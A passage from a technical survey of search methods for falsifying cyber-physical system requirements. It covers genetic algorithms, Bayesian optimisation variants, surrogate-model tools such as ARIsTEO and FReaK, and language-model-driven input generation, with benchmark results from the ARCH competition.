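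Dynasto used 3,000 simulations for learning and 1,000 for the genetic search, and found 60–70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone found with 4,000. To count distinct patterns, Humeniuk and colleagues turned each failure into a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and grouped similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 patterns. They report in their conclusion that Dynasto found over 22% more patterns than the baselines. In their detailed results, it found about 50% more than the learned adversary alone, and about 20% more than a version that trained the adversary and evolved the starting conditions at the same time.

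Much of the gain in variety came simply from changing the starting conditions. When random search replaced the genetic algorithm in the second step, it found significantly fewer failures, and on one controller the genetic algorithm's advantage was 31%. But the genetic algorithm found only about 10% more failure patterns, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### The cost of a generation

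The number of simulations is roughly the population size times the number of generations. Under the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations, Waga's population of 150 would get ten generations, while CMA-ES with a population of 10 would get 150. A larger population covers more of the input space but gives the search fewer chances to use its results to choose new inputs.

The simulations within a generation don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, unlike the steps of an annealing walk. Ten computers could run ten separate annealing walks at once, one on each, but CMA-ES would take the same time and use all the results in a single search. If each simulation takes an hour, 150 computers could run ten generations of 150 simulations in ten hours.

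*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a platform that runs evolutionary searches this way on 12 driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The paper reports that the number of scenarios completed in a fixed time grew almost linearly with the number of simulators running in parallel. The gains stop once there is a simulator for every member of the population, because the next generation can't start until the slowest run has finished.

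Parallel computing saves time but doesn't reduce the number of simulations, and a genetic algorithm may use many of them on children that are obviously worse than their parents. It normally has no model to predict the score, so it can't rule these children out before simulating them. Some hybrids add such a model. BEACON, for example, combines an evolution strategy with Bayesian optimisation.

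## Bayesian optimisation: choosing each simulation from a model of the score

Bayesian optimisation fits an approximation of the score, called a surrogate model, to the results of all earlier simulations. It uses this model to predict the scores of inputs it hasn't tried, then simulates the input that looks most worthwhile. A prediction takes a fraction of a second, so the search can compare thousands of candidates before spending an hour simulating one.

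### A prediction and an uncertainty for every input

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any input it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation s, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that the scores of any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and that nearby inputs have similar scores. A function called the kernel states how similar. One common kernel gives two inputs at distance d a correlation of

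r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

Suppose the input is a single throttle value, and the only run so far, at throttle 50, scored 10. Before any runs, the model's prediction is 0 ± 10 everywhere. The length scale ℓ is 10. After the run, the prediction at another throttle value is 10r, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score there and the score at 50. At throttle 55, the prediction is 8.8 ± 4.7. At throttle 80, the run at 50 provides almost no information, so the prediction is 0.1 ± 10.

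With many runs, the formulas become

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here y lists the scores so far, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of simulated inputs, k holds its values between x and each simulated input, and σ² allows for noise in the scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of earlier scores, and the scores of inputs close to x usually get most of the weight.

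In falsification, the score that the model assumes for unexplored regions matters. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, set it to zero because they have no prior knowledge of the system. But zero is the boundary of failure, so the model predicts that inputs in every unexplored region will come close to failing. Many programs instead use the average score of the runs so far.

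The search normally picks the length scales that make the observed scores most probable. If each number in the input has its own length scale, the fitted values can show which numbers don't affect the score. On AT1, the last two throttle points would eventually get very long length scales, because changing them never changes the score.

### The loop

1. Simulate some random inputs and compute their scores.
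2. Fit the Gaussian process to all runs so far.
3. Rank untried inputs with an acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number.
4. Simulate the top-ranked input. If its score is negative, stop and report a counterexample.
5. Add the run to the data and return to step 2.

Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, use twice as many random inputs in step 1 as there are numbers in the list, which would be 20 for the ten-number format. Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, but it needs no simulations. The acquisition function is a known formula, so a program can search it with gradients from many starting points.

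### Choosing between two candidates

An acquisition function has to weigh inputs with a good predicted score against inputs about which little is known. Expected improvement is the average amount by which an input would beat the best score so far, f, counting any worse result as zero:

EI(x) = (f − μ)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (f − μ)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The search picks the input with the highest value.

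The lower confidence bound is an optimistic guess at how low the score might be:

LCB(x) = μ − κs.

The search picks the input with the lowest value, and a larger κ makes it explore more.

Suppose the best score so far is 4. Candidate A has a prediction of 3.5 ± 0.5 and candidate B has 6 ± 4.

| Measure | A: 3.5 ± 0.5 | B: 6 ± 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.54 | 0.79 | B |
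| Lower confidence bound, κ = 0.5 | 3.25 | 4 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, κ = 2 | 2.5 | −2 | B |
| Chance of a score below 4 | 84% | 31% | A |
| Chance of a score below 0 | practically nil | 7% | B |

Only the last row measures what matters for falsification. A will probably lower the best score slightly, but a score of 3.5 isn't a counterexample. Expected improvement is slightly higher for B here, but the order can easily reverse. If B's uncertainty were 3 instead of 4, its expected improvement would drop to 0.45 and the search would simulate A, even though B would still have a 2% chance of failing and A almost none.

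Ramezani and colleagues therefore adapted an older rule, probability of improvement, which normally ranks inputs by their chance of beating the best score so far. They replaced the best score with a fixed target τ of 0 or −1, so the rule ranks inputs by their chance of failing. The search picks the input with the lowest (μ − τ)/s, which is 7 for A and 1.5 for B when τ is 0.

They also tested the lower confidence bound with a κ that grows during the search and equals √(0.125·ln(2j + 1)) at simulation j. This rule would choose A for about the first 30 simulations and B after that. A fourth rule, Thompson sampling, draws one random function from the model and simulates the input where that function is lowest. If the model treats A and B as independent, Thompson sampling would choose B over A about 27% of the time.

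### Where the plain method breaks down

The model needs runs near an input to predict its score, but when each input is a list of 40 numbers, a thousand runs are too few to cover the possibilities. The model's uncertainty is greatest at the edges of the allowed box, because an input there has earlier runs only on one side. Acquisition functions that reward uncertainty therefore repeatedly choose inputs at the edges and corners. This works well if the failure is at a corner, as on AT1, but badly if it is in the interior.

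Plateaus are a second problem. If every run has the same score, the model predicts that score almost everywhere, and inputs differ only in how uncertain the prediction is. The search then spreads its runs out, much like random search but with more computation. A jump in the score, such as one caused by a gear change, violates the assumption that nearby inputs have similar scores and makes the predictions on both sides of the jump less accurate.

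The third is the computation needed for fitting, which grows with the cube of the number of runs because the program has to solve equations with the matrix K. A fit to 1,000 runs takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic as a fit to 100. On a fast model such as the automatic transmission, the fitting can take longer than the simulations.

### Searching in fewer directions

One remedy for long lists is to search only a few random combinations of the numbers. For a list of 40, a random embedding with four dimensions works like this:

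1. Draw a random matrix with 40 rows and 4 columns.
2. Let Bayesian optimisation choose a point with four coordinates.
3. Multiply the point by the matrix to get 40 numbers.
4. Move any number that is outside its range to the nearest limit, and simulate the result.
5. Fit the Gaussian process to the four coordinates and the score.

This can work if the score depends on only a few directions in the full space, since a random selection of directions is then likely to capture most of the variation. Deshmukh and colleagues brought the technique to falsification in 2017. According to Ramezani and colleagues, Deshmukh's team got results comparable to those of CMA-ES, but used a different embedding for each example and gave no clear advice on how to choose one. Step 4 also puts many simulated inputs on the boundary, which brings back the old problem. *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional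 Bayesian Optimization* (2021) found that some design choices in such methods hurt performance.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the technique on a simulated car that has to stop before an obstacle. The search controlled 100 successive sensor readings of the obstacle's position, each up to half a metre wrong. Over ten repeats of 250 simulations, ordinary Bayesian optimisation on all 100 numbers found the most counterexamples. Results got worse the more the embedding compressed the input, and random search did worst of all. Every reading affects the car's acceleration, so this problem may not have a few directions that matter most.

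### Searching in a box that grows and shrinks

TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimisation, keeps all the numbers but models only a small part of the space at a time. That part is a box around the best input so far, called the trust region:

1. Simulate some random inputs and centre a box on the best one.
2. Fit a Gaussian process for the box and use an acquisition function to choose the next input inside it.
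3. If several simulations in a row improve on the best score, double the sides of the box. If several in a row fail to, halve them.
4. If the box becomes too small, discard it and start a new one.

The box stays centred on the best input found so far. The model only has to describe the score inside the box, and the search is no longer drawn to the edges of the full space, where uncertainty is large. In the version that Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) tested in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, the box starts with sides of 0.75, can grow to 1.5, and ends below about 0.008, so seven halvings in a row from the starting size would end it.

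SOAR, or stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart, also searches locally, but keeps a model of the whole space. It uses this global model to choose where to begin a local search, and a local model to choose the simulations around that point. When the local search stops making progress, SOAR updates the global model with those runs and uses it to choose the next starting point. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method found failures faster than existing searches. S-TaLiRo's developers mostly used SOAR instead of simulated annealing in the 2020 competition.

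If SOAR finds no failure, it can also use its model to estimate how certain it is that none exists. *Part-X*, another algorithm with this aim, estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may occur.

### Adding a guess about where failures are

An engineer may already suspect where a system fails, for example at extreme pedal positions. πBO lets the search use such a guess. The engineer writes it as a probability distribution π(x) over inputs, and at simulation j the search maximises

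acquisition value × π(x)^(b/j),

where b expresses the engineer's confidence. The exponent shrinks as j grows, so a wrong guess gradually loses its influence.

Ramezani and colleagues used a U-shaped distribution that gives each of the outer two quarters of a range a weight of 0.4 and each of the inner two a weight of 0.1, so an outer quarter is four times as likely as an inner one. With 40 independent numbers these factors multiply, which makes a wrong guess much harder to overcome. If b is 0.7, an input with all 40 numbers in the outer quarters still has an advantage of about 49 to 1 over an input with all 40 in the inner quarters at simulation 10. By simulation 100, the advantage has fallen to about 1.5 to 1.

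### Trust regions, corners and lines

To find out which of these changes help, Ramezani and colleagues compared plain Bayesian optimisation with πBO and four versions of TuRBO, one for each acquisition rule. They included two competitors that don't use a surrogate model:

- Line search draws a random line through the input space, tries up to three improvements along it, and then draws another. Its lines extend beyond the input limits, so it often ends up testing corners.
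- Corner-random search alternates between a corner of the input box and a uniformly random point, and ignores the scores.

The benchmarks included the automatic transmission, the chain of five cars, the F-16, a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a neural network that positions a magnet. Each input consisted of 2 to 126 numbers. Each method had 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations on each of 62 combinations of requirement and input format. All runs used ordinary robustness as the score.

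Every method succeeded in all or nearly all runs on 35 of the combinations, and no method succeeded on three others. Ramezani and colleagues divided the remaining 24 into two groups by whether corner-random search could solve them easily. The table gives the average percentage of successful runs.

| Method | 13 solved by corner-random search | 11 hard for it | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 97 | 16 | 60 |
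| πBO | 93 | 40 | 69 |
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 79 | 80 | 79 |
| TuRBO, Thompson sampling | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| TuRBO, chance of a score below −1 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| TuRBO, chance of a score below 0 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Line search | 91 | 65 | 79 |
| Corner-random search | 100 | 9 | 58 |

Plain Bayesian optimisation behaves much like corner-random search, as expected from its preference for edges. TuRBO is far better on the hard group, and Ramezani and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the other methods on difficult requirements and on inputs with many dimensions. But TuRBO's advantage depends on how the benchmarks are divided. Over all 24 benchmarks, line search, which fits no model, does as well as the best version of TuRBO.

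The methods differed most clearly on AT6a and its two companion requirements, in an input format with 40 numbers. Plain Bayesian optimisation and corner-random search failed in all 60 runs, and πBO, whose guess about the edges was misleading, succeeded in one. TuRBO with the lower confidence bound and line search both succeeded in all 60, but TuRBO took 225 to 300 simulations on average, while line search needed only 75 to 127.

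One requirement for the five-car chain is that within every 30 seconds, the last gap must reach at least 8 and stay there for 20 seconds. Only a small region of inputs violates this requirement. With 40 numbers describing each input, TuRBO with the lower confidence bound found a violation in 95% of runs, compared with 10% for line search.

TuRBO did worst when the failure was at the edge of the input space. On a magnet-controller requirement with 12 input numbers, plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded in every run, while the versions of TuRBO succeeded in 10% to 25% of runs. Ramezani and colleagues attribute this to TuRBO never testing inputs at the limits of their ranges. TuRBO also did poorly on an artificial problem with two input numbers, where the failure is in a corner and the score slopes away from it. Because TuRBO searches in a box centred on the best score, it follows the slope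 away from the failure.

None of the methods did well on a requirement that forbids a particular sequence of gears, and the best success rate was 45%. The requirement's score has only two possible values, one for a pass and one for a failure, so the model has nothing to learn from passing runs.

The evidence for a special acquisition function is weak. Aiming directly at failure, though sensible, did not produce more failures in this study. The lower confidence bound has the highest average success rate on the hard group, and Ramezani and colleagues recommend it, but its lead comes from the five-car requirement alone. On that requirement it succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 60% for the target of −1, 45% for Thompson sampling and none for the target of 0. On the other ten hard cases, all four averaged between 76% and 79%, with Thompson sampling slightly ahead.

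The input format could matter more than any of these choices. With an input of eight numbers, every method falsified AT1 in every run. Corner-random search needed 5 simulations on average, plain Bayesian optimisation 7, and TuRBO about 80. With 40 numbers, no method falsified it in any of 20 runs. The other two unsolved cases both concern a steam condenser. Ramezani, Åkesson and two other researchers had already falsified it in 2021 with a pulse-shaped input, by searching for the right period.

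### One model for each clause

A Gaussian process fits smooth functions best, but the minimums and maximums in robustness create kinks. One remedy is to model the smooth parts separately and then combine the predictions.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial score, the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65, for w between 0 and 10. The score is negative on less than 2% of that range, around a kink where the two curves cross. With one model of the combined score, the search took over 35 steps to find the minimum, and in 5 of 15 repeats it failed to find it. With separate models of the sine and the cosine, it found the minimum in about five steps every time.

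For a real requirement, the paper's method fits one Gaussian process to each comparison in the formula. To rank an untried input, it computes a lower confidence bound for each comparison, then applies the usual minimums and maximums to those bounds. In the paper's example, a quadcopter with less than 30% battery must stay below 3 metres, which gives the score max(battery − 0.3, 3 − height). If the two lower bounds for an input are −0.1 and −1.5, the combined bound is −0.1, so the input might break the rule and could be worth simulating.

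The test used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Each search ran 200 simulations and was repeated ten times. Searches with separate models found far more counterexamples than the alternatives. Searches with a single model of the whole score found fewer than random search, apparently because the model fit the score so poorly that it led them away from the failures. The few they found were more severe than those from random search, though. Their lowest score averaged −0.39, against −0.04 for random search and −0.54 for separate models.

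minBO uses the same idea for requirements that consist of several clauses joined by "and". Peltomäki and Porres (2022) describe its steps in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*:

1. Simulate random inputs and record a separate score for each clause.
2. Fit one Gaussian process per clause.
3. For each clause, find the input with the highest expected improvement over the lowest score so far on any clause.
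4. Of these candidates, simulate the one with the highest expected improvement.
5. Add its scores to the data and return to step 2.

Each simulation provides data for every model, so a clause with large numbers no longer hides one with small numbers. The original paper, *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, by Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, compared minBO with a similar method that uses only the overall minimum. According to Peltomäki and Porres's summary, minBO was never worse, and it was significantly better where the clauses had very different scales, including on an F-16 autopilot. Units may still affect step 4, because an expected improvement in engine revolutions is not directly comparable with one in road speed.

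Modelling the clauses separately requires one model per clause at every step, which takes a lot of computation for long requirements. ConBO, which has taken part in the yearly competition, also uses this approach.

Peltomäki and Porres report that minBO needed 68.7 simulations on average to break the requirement AT6abc, while their own method needed 22.8. Their method trains one neural network to propose inputs and another to predict their scores. They took minBO's figure from the original paper and did not rerun it, so the conditions may differ. They also explain the gap by noting that a newly trained network tends to propose values near the middle of every range. This makes the pedal input nearly constant, which breaks AT6abc easily, so this advantage has little to do with the quality of the models.

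### BEACON: a hybrid with an evolution strategy

Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, combine Bayesian optimisation with ideas from CMA-ES. Their method, like TuRBO, searches in a moving box, but it calculates the box from several good inputs:

1. Simulate 20 random inputs and keep the five with the lowest scores.
2. For each number in the input, compute the mean and standard deviation over those five. The new box extends one standard deviation to either side of the mean.
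3. Use Bayesian optimisation with the lower confidence bound to choose 20 simulations inside the box.
4. Take the best five of these and return to step 2. If two boxes bring no improvement, move to an unexplored region.

The algorithm in the box uses less of CMA-ES than the description suggests. It does not account for which numbers should vary together, and it measures the spread around the new mean, as the cross-entropy method does.

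Yancosek and Baheri compared the hybrid with plain Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES on five systems, with 150 repeats for each simulation budget. They measured the violation rate, the percentage of all simulations that broke the requirement. CMA-ES had no budget and ran until it stopped by itself.

| System | BEACON, 100 / 500 simulations | Plain Bayesian, 100 / 500 simulations | CMA-ES (average simulations) |
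|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 75 / 83 | 52 / 81 | 87 (4,788) |
| Automatic transmission | 75 / 75 | 53 / 86 | 84 (4,744) |
| Magnet controller | 85 / 84 | 80 / 75 | 92 (1,157) |
| F-16 | 90 / 87 | 77 / 81 | 54 (6,442) |
| Fuel controller | 15 / 16 | 16 / 15 | 17 (14,363) |

With 100 simulations, the hybrid was clearly ahead on the first two systems and the F-16. With 500, plain Bayesian optimisation overtook it on the transmission. On the fuel controller, the three methods were practically equal.

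These figures are weak evidence of how quickly each method finds a first failure. When three quarters of all simulations break the requirement, even the initial random inputs probably include a counterexample. In the F-16 test, the search could also vary the aircraft's starting altitude and speed. Ramezani and colleagues used a harder version in which only the three angles vary, and plain Bayesian optimisation found a counterexample in only 25% of runs of up to 1,000 simulations. The large simulation counts for CMA-ES show when it stopped, and it may have found its first failure much earlier. The comparison is more relevant to a tester who wants to collect many failures in few simulations.

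### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Engineers often have a fast, rough simulator as well as a slow, precise one. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation uses both in one search. In falsification, the idea goes back at least to a 2019 talk, *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, and testers have since tried it with driving simulators.

The method first needs a model of how the two simulators are related. Shahrooei and colleagues use

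precise score = η × rough score + gap,

where η is a constant that the model learns, and the gap is a second Gaussian process for whatever the rough simulator gets wrong. A run on either simulator therefore improves the predictions for both.

The search then chooses both an input and a simulator. For each pair, it estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about which input has the lowest score, and divides that by the computing time the run takes. If a rough run provides a tenth of the information of a precise one in a twentieth of the time, the search picks the rough run.

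In their first study, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri assumed that a precise run takes five times as much computation as a rough one. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method replaced up to 20% of the precise runs with rough ones, which at that ratio reduces total computation by at most 16%.

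The 2024 study measured the simulators' relative cost by multiplying the ratio of their running times by the similarity of their outputs, which is at most 1. This makes the rough simulator's cost somewhat higher than its running time alone would, so the savings in time may be larger than reported. The study tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning on five tasks, with two simulators or with a third of intermediate precision. Each search had 200 steps. The last column compares the cost of finding one real counterexample with that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the precise simulator alone.

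| Task | Cost of a precise run, in rough runs | Precise runs, with two simulators | Reduction in cost per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23% | 32–50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% | 65–69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 11% | 18–26% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 8% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 61–70% |

The ranges cover the versions with two and three simulators. It is unclear which version needed less computation for the pole and merging. The reported percentages show less with three simulators, but according to the paper's discussion, using three took close to as much computation as using the precise simulator alone.

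On the highway task with two simulators, the average run took about 17% as much computation as a precise one, but the computation needed per counterexample fell by only about a quarter. A main reason is that many inputs that fail in the rough simulator pass in the precise one, so every counterexample from a rough simulator has to be confirmed with a precise run. Combining the simulators still produced fewer false alarms than searching only on a rough one.

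On every task except the lunar lander, the combined search also found fewer real counterexamples in its 200 steps than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did on the precise simulator. TuRBO, using only the precise simulator, found the most on three of the five tasks. It used more simulation effort per counterexample than the combined search on almost every task, but less than the three-simulator version on the highway task. Shahrooei and colleagues attribute this to TuRBO's strength with longer inputs, since the input for that task has nine numbers.

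## Searches that use more than the score: engineers' hints, models of the system and language models

Annealing, evolution strategies and ordinary Bayesian optimisation treat AT1 as a list of ten unlabelled numbers and a score. They don't use the fact that the first seven numbers are throttle positions, or that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. A search can get this kind of knowledge from an engineer's hint, from a model of the system fitted to earlier runs, or from a language model that reads the signal names.

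### Engineers' hints

The simplest hint is that failures often occur at extreme inputs. πBO takes such a hint as a probability distribution, while FalCAuN, Waga's competition tool, builds it into the input format. Khandait and colleagues report that on the automatic transmission, FalCAuN allows only 0, 50 or 100 for the throttle and 0 or 325 for the brake, with a new choice every two seconds. This makes the search much smaller, but FalCAuN may be unable to find a failure that needs the throttle held near 35.

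ATheNA accepts more specific hints. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, describe how an engineer writes a second fitness function, and simulated annealing then minimises

p × robustness + (1 − p) × hint,

where the weight p lies between 0 and 1. Their example for AT1 is the average brake value minus the average throttle value, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Full throttle without braking gives −1, and half throttle with a quarter of the brake gives −0.25. The hint therefore rewards heavier throttle even when the change barely affects the top speed.

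As with other combined scores, a negative total doesn't prove a violation, so ATheNA stops only when the robustness itself is negative.

Formica and colleagues tested 39 combinations of a requirement and an input range, with 50 runs per combination and up to 300 simulations per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a counterexample. The individual rows use the competition's input ranges.

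| Requirement | Hint only | Equal weights | Robustness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT51: stay in first gear after shifting into it | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| AT54: the same for fourth gear | 62 | 50 | 4 |
| AT6a: low speed if the engine stays slow | 40 | 96 | 100 |
| Five cars: every gap stays above 7.5 | 42 | 80 | 62 |
| F-16 stays above the ground | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| All 39 combinations | 57 | 65 | 57 |

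The hints helped most on the gear requirements, where robustness is flat. The hint for AT6a was to keep the average throttle near 45% with little braking. Used alone, it did much worse than robustness. Mixing hints with robustness worked best on average, but the right weight varied. Choosing the best of seven weights for each combination raises the overall figure to 69%. That figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose the weights using the same runs they then counted.

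Hints also take work to write. One of the researchers spent about five hours on each model, reading about it, inspecting its blocks and running it on about ten inputs. Writing each hint then took about five minutes. In a smaller trial, two undergraduates wrote hints from a short description alone, in about six minutes each. For five of six requirements, at least one student's hint led to a counterexample. But the trial used only one run of up to 1,500 simulations per hint and included no random search for comparison.

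Some hints nearly describe a failure-inducing input. For example, the hint for AT51 steers the first three throttle points towards 35, 0 and 50. ATheNA competes with this hint, although competition rules bar input formats that build in knowledge of the solutions.

### A cheap copy of the system: ARIsTEO

The surrogate in Bayesian optimisation predicts only the score. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distinguishes this from a surrogate of the system, which predicts the output signals. A system surrogate can learn more from each simulation, because a 50-second run sampled every 0.01 seconds provides about 5,000 values of each output but only one score. The same system surrogate can also be used for several requirements.

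ARIsTEO, which Menghi, Nejati and colleagues introduced in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), works like this:

1. Run the real simulator on a few inputs and record the outputs.
2. Fit a surrogate to these recordings.
3. Run an ordinary falsification search on the surrogate until it finds an input that fails there.
4. Simulate that input on the real system. If it fails, report a counterexample.
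5. Otherwise, add the run to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

In the competition, ARIsTEO starts from a single real simulation and fits a very simple surrogate. For one input u and one output y, the formula is

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3),

where t counts time steps, so there are only four numbers to fit. This formula can't reproduce a gear change, but it only has to suggest inputs worth simulating. Step 4 catches the false alarms, at a cost of one real simulation each.

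On five public Simulink models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo and took 31% less time to find them. Menghi and colleagues also tested a satellite model that needs about 84 minutes to simulate one day. The search chose four temperature signals with 16 control points each, and one requirement was that the satellite's orientation stay within two degrees of its target. ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements they tested, in about four hours each, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. At 84 minutes per run, four hours allows fewer than three simulations, so S-TaLiRo had almost no scores to guide its search. The comparison shows how useful a surrogate is when simulations are this slow, but gives little evidence about searches that have time for hundreds of runs.

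ARIsTEO never found an input that violates AT1 in the 2025 or 2026 competition. A likely reason is that step 3 stops at the first input that fails on the surrogate. That input may be far from full throttle and fail only because the surrogate is inaccurate.

### Solving for the worst run: FReaK

FReaK looks for the worst run its surrogate can produce. To make this possible, it uses a surrogate that is linear, meaning that each new value is a weighted sum of earlier values and inputs. Most real systems aren't linear, but adding extra variables can make them nearly so. This is the idea behind Koopman models. Take the system

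x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + x(t)².

The square makes the system nonlinear. If z stands for x², then z(t+1) = 0.81·z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + z(t), so the system is linear in x, y and z. Few real systems become exactly linear this easily. FReaK adds as many as 20 variables, built from waves with random frequencies, and fits the linear model that best matches the recorded runs.

As Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues explain in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (2024), a program can compute the set of states that a linear model can reach from all allowed inputs. FReaK combines this set with the requirement in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can record, for example, which side of an "or" determines the score. A solver returns the model's least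 robust run, and FReaK simulates its input on the real system. If the real run passes, FReaK adds it to the data and refits the model.

Bak and colleagues report that FReaK needed fewer simulations than every competing tool on 16 of 19 benchmarks from the 2022 competition. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), it needed an average of 4.8 simulations on AT1. But the solver's computation can grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables, and *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this step as the bottleneck. Coarse time steps keep the problem small but can miss important behaviour. On the fuel controller, a step of 5 seconds was too coarse, so the team used 1 second.

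Two other approaches use different kinds of model. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine from runs of the system and checks it against the requirement with standard proof tools. Some of the failures it reports are false because it ignores some of what happens between sampled moments. The 2026 study of neural ODEs learns differential equations as a surrogate, so the search can use gradient descent on them even though the real system provides no gradient.

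### Feedback during the run: CRLFal

CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool that gets a reward after each step of a run, uses two neural networks. The actor reads the current outputs and picks the next input, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Khandait and colleagues call the method causation-aware because the reward reflects each step's contribution to a violation.

The agent can therefore respond to what the car is doing, for example by releasing the throttle just after a gear change, whereas an ordinary search fixes the whole signal in advance. This requires a simulator that accepts inputs one step at a time and enough simulations to train the networks. In the competition, CRLFal had a budget of 100 simulations per run.

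### Language models that propose the next input

LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, asks a language model for each new input. For AT1, the full prompt contains:

- the requirement as a formula, and the name of the output it restricts, "speed"
- a range and a label for each of the ten numbers, such as the throttle level at 0 seconds
- the last ten inputs and their scores
- the car's speed in those runs at the times of the control points
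- the critical time of each run, which is the moment that determined its score, and the speed at that moment

The model outputs ten numbers. The program runs the simulation with them, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The program needs no initial random runs, so the model generates even the first input.

For AT1, the critical time is when the car is fastest. It is harder to find for nested requirements, such as requiring a signal to reach zero between 1 and 3 seconds after every moment in the first 10 seconds. In one of the paper's examples, the window for second 2, which runs from second 3 to second 5, has the lowest peak, and that peak occurs at second 3. Lowering the signal at second 3 reduces the score, so second 3 is the critical time.

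The main experiment ran OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort on 21 competition requirements, with ten runs per requirement and at most 100 simulations per run. The last column gives the best tool for each requirement from the 2025 competition, which was ARIsTEO for CC5 and FReaK for all the others. In each case, the best tool succeeded in all ten runs.

| Requirement | Successful runs out of 10 | Average simulations | Best 2025 tool, average simulations |
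|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car below 120 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| AT2: engine below 4750 rpm | 10 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| AT51: stay in first gear | 0 | – | 8.7 |
| AT52: stay in second gear | 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AT53: stay in third gear | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| AT54: stay in fourth gear | 0 | – | 2.4 |
| AT6a | 10 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| AT6b | 10 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| AT6c | 10 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| AT6abc | 10 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| NN: magnet settles near its target | 1 | 97.0 | 2.0 |
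| NN with a wider tolerance | 0 | – | 30.9 |
| NNx: magnet follows a set course | 10 | 1.0 | 192.3 |
| CC1: last gap at most 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| CC2: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| CC3: rule for the first and last gaps | 10 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| CC4: last gap regularly stays above 8 | 5 | 58.6 | 176.7 |
| CC5: last gap must follow the first | 10 | 17.1 | 31.4 |
| CCx: every gap above 7.5 | 10 | 9.0 | 110.5 |
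| F-16 stays above the ground | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steam condenser: pressure within limits | 0 | – | 45.1 |

LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, when tools were ranked by successful runs and then by average number of simulations. It broke six of the requirements on the first simulation in every run. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations, while the competition tools could use up to 1,500, so it might have succeeded in more runs with a higher limit, for example on CC4.

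It failed completely on AT51, AT54, the steam condenser and one version of the magnet requirement. On the other version, it succeeded once, while random search succeeded in all ten runs, averaging 38.6 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues blame the gear failures on plateaus in the score, and suggest that the method does worse when signal names give few clues about cause and effect. All the language models they tested date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so these failures don't show what a current model would miss.

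GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, uses a similar loop with the larger GPT-5. It requests up to eight inputs at a time. A filter discards any that are out of range or repeat an earlier input, and these don't count towards the simulation budget. With each input, the model outputs a short reason and the earlier input it builds on, so an engineer can check afterwards whether the search was refining earlier inputs or trying new ideas. GLLMPro broke AT51 and AT54 in every run in the competition's fixed format, though random search needed fewer simulations for both.

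### The price of each step

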